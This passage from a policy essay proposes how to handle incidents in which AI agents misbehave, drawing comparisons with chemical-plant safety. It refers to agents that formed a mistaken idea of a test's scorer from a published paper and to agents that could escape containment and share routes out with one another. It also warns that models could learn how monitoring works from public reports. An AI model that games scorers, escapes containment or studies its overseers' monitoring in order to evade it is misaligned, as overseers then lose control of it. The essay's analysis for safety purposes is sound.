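Companies can disclose these incidents to one another much as they would accidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically, and independent researchers to investigate or at least review the worst. OpenAI gave METR about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, which is evidence that terrorists would not provide after an attack. Publication needs more care, because a future model could learn from a public report how its developer's monitoring works. The agents in this incident had got their mistaken idea of the scorer from the published paper describing the test. Developers should therefore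 share details of their monitoring with regulators and one another in confidence, as chemical plants might share the position of a vulnerable valve. This will make it harder for outsiders to tell whether the monitoring is any good.

Accountability needs the least change because it has always been aimed at people. A fine can influence a company that runs thousands of AI agents without the usual safeguards, even though it cannot deter the agents themselves. Strict liability would avoid most of the current argument between California and OpenAI over foreseeability.

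Technical standards have to stop assuming that failures are independent. Suppose a company runs 20,000 agents, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 86 percent. If the agents are isolated from one another, about two get out on average. If they can communicate, all 20,000 can use a way out that any one of them finds. Barriers between agents are therefore as important as the barrier around them.

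Simple limits are harder to get around. Forlini reports that OpenAI's agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time and computing power to spend on a problem that might be impossible. A developer could cap the time and computing power without having to guess what the agents would try next, much as a chemical plant can store less of a poison.
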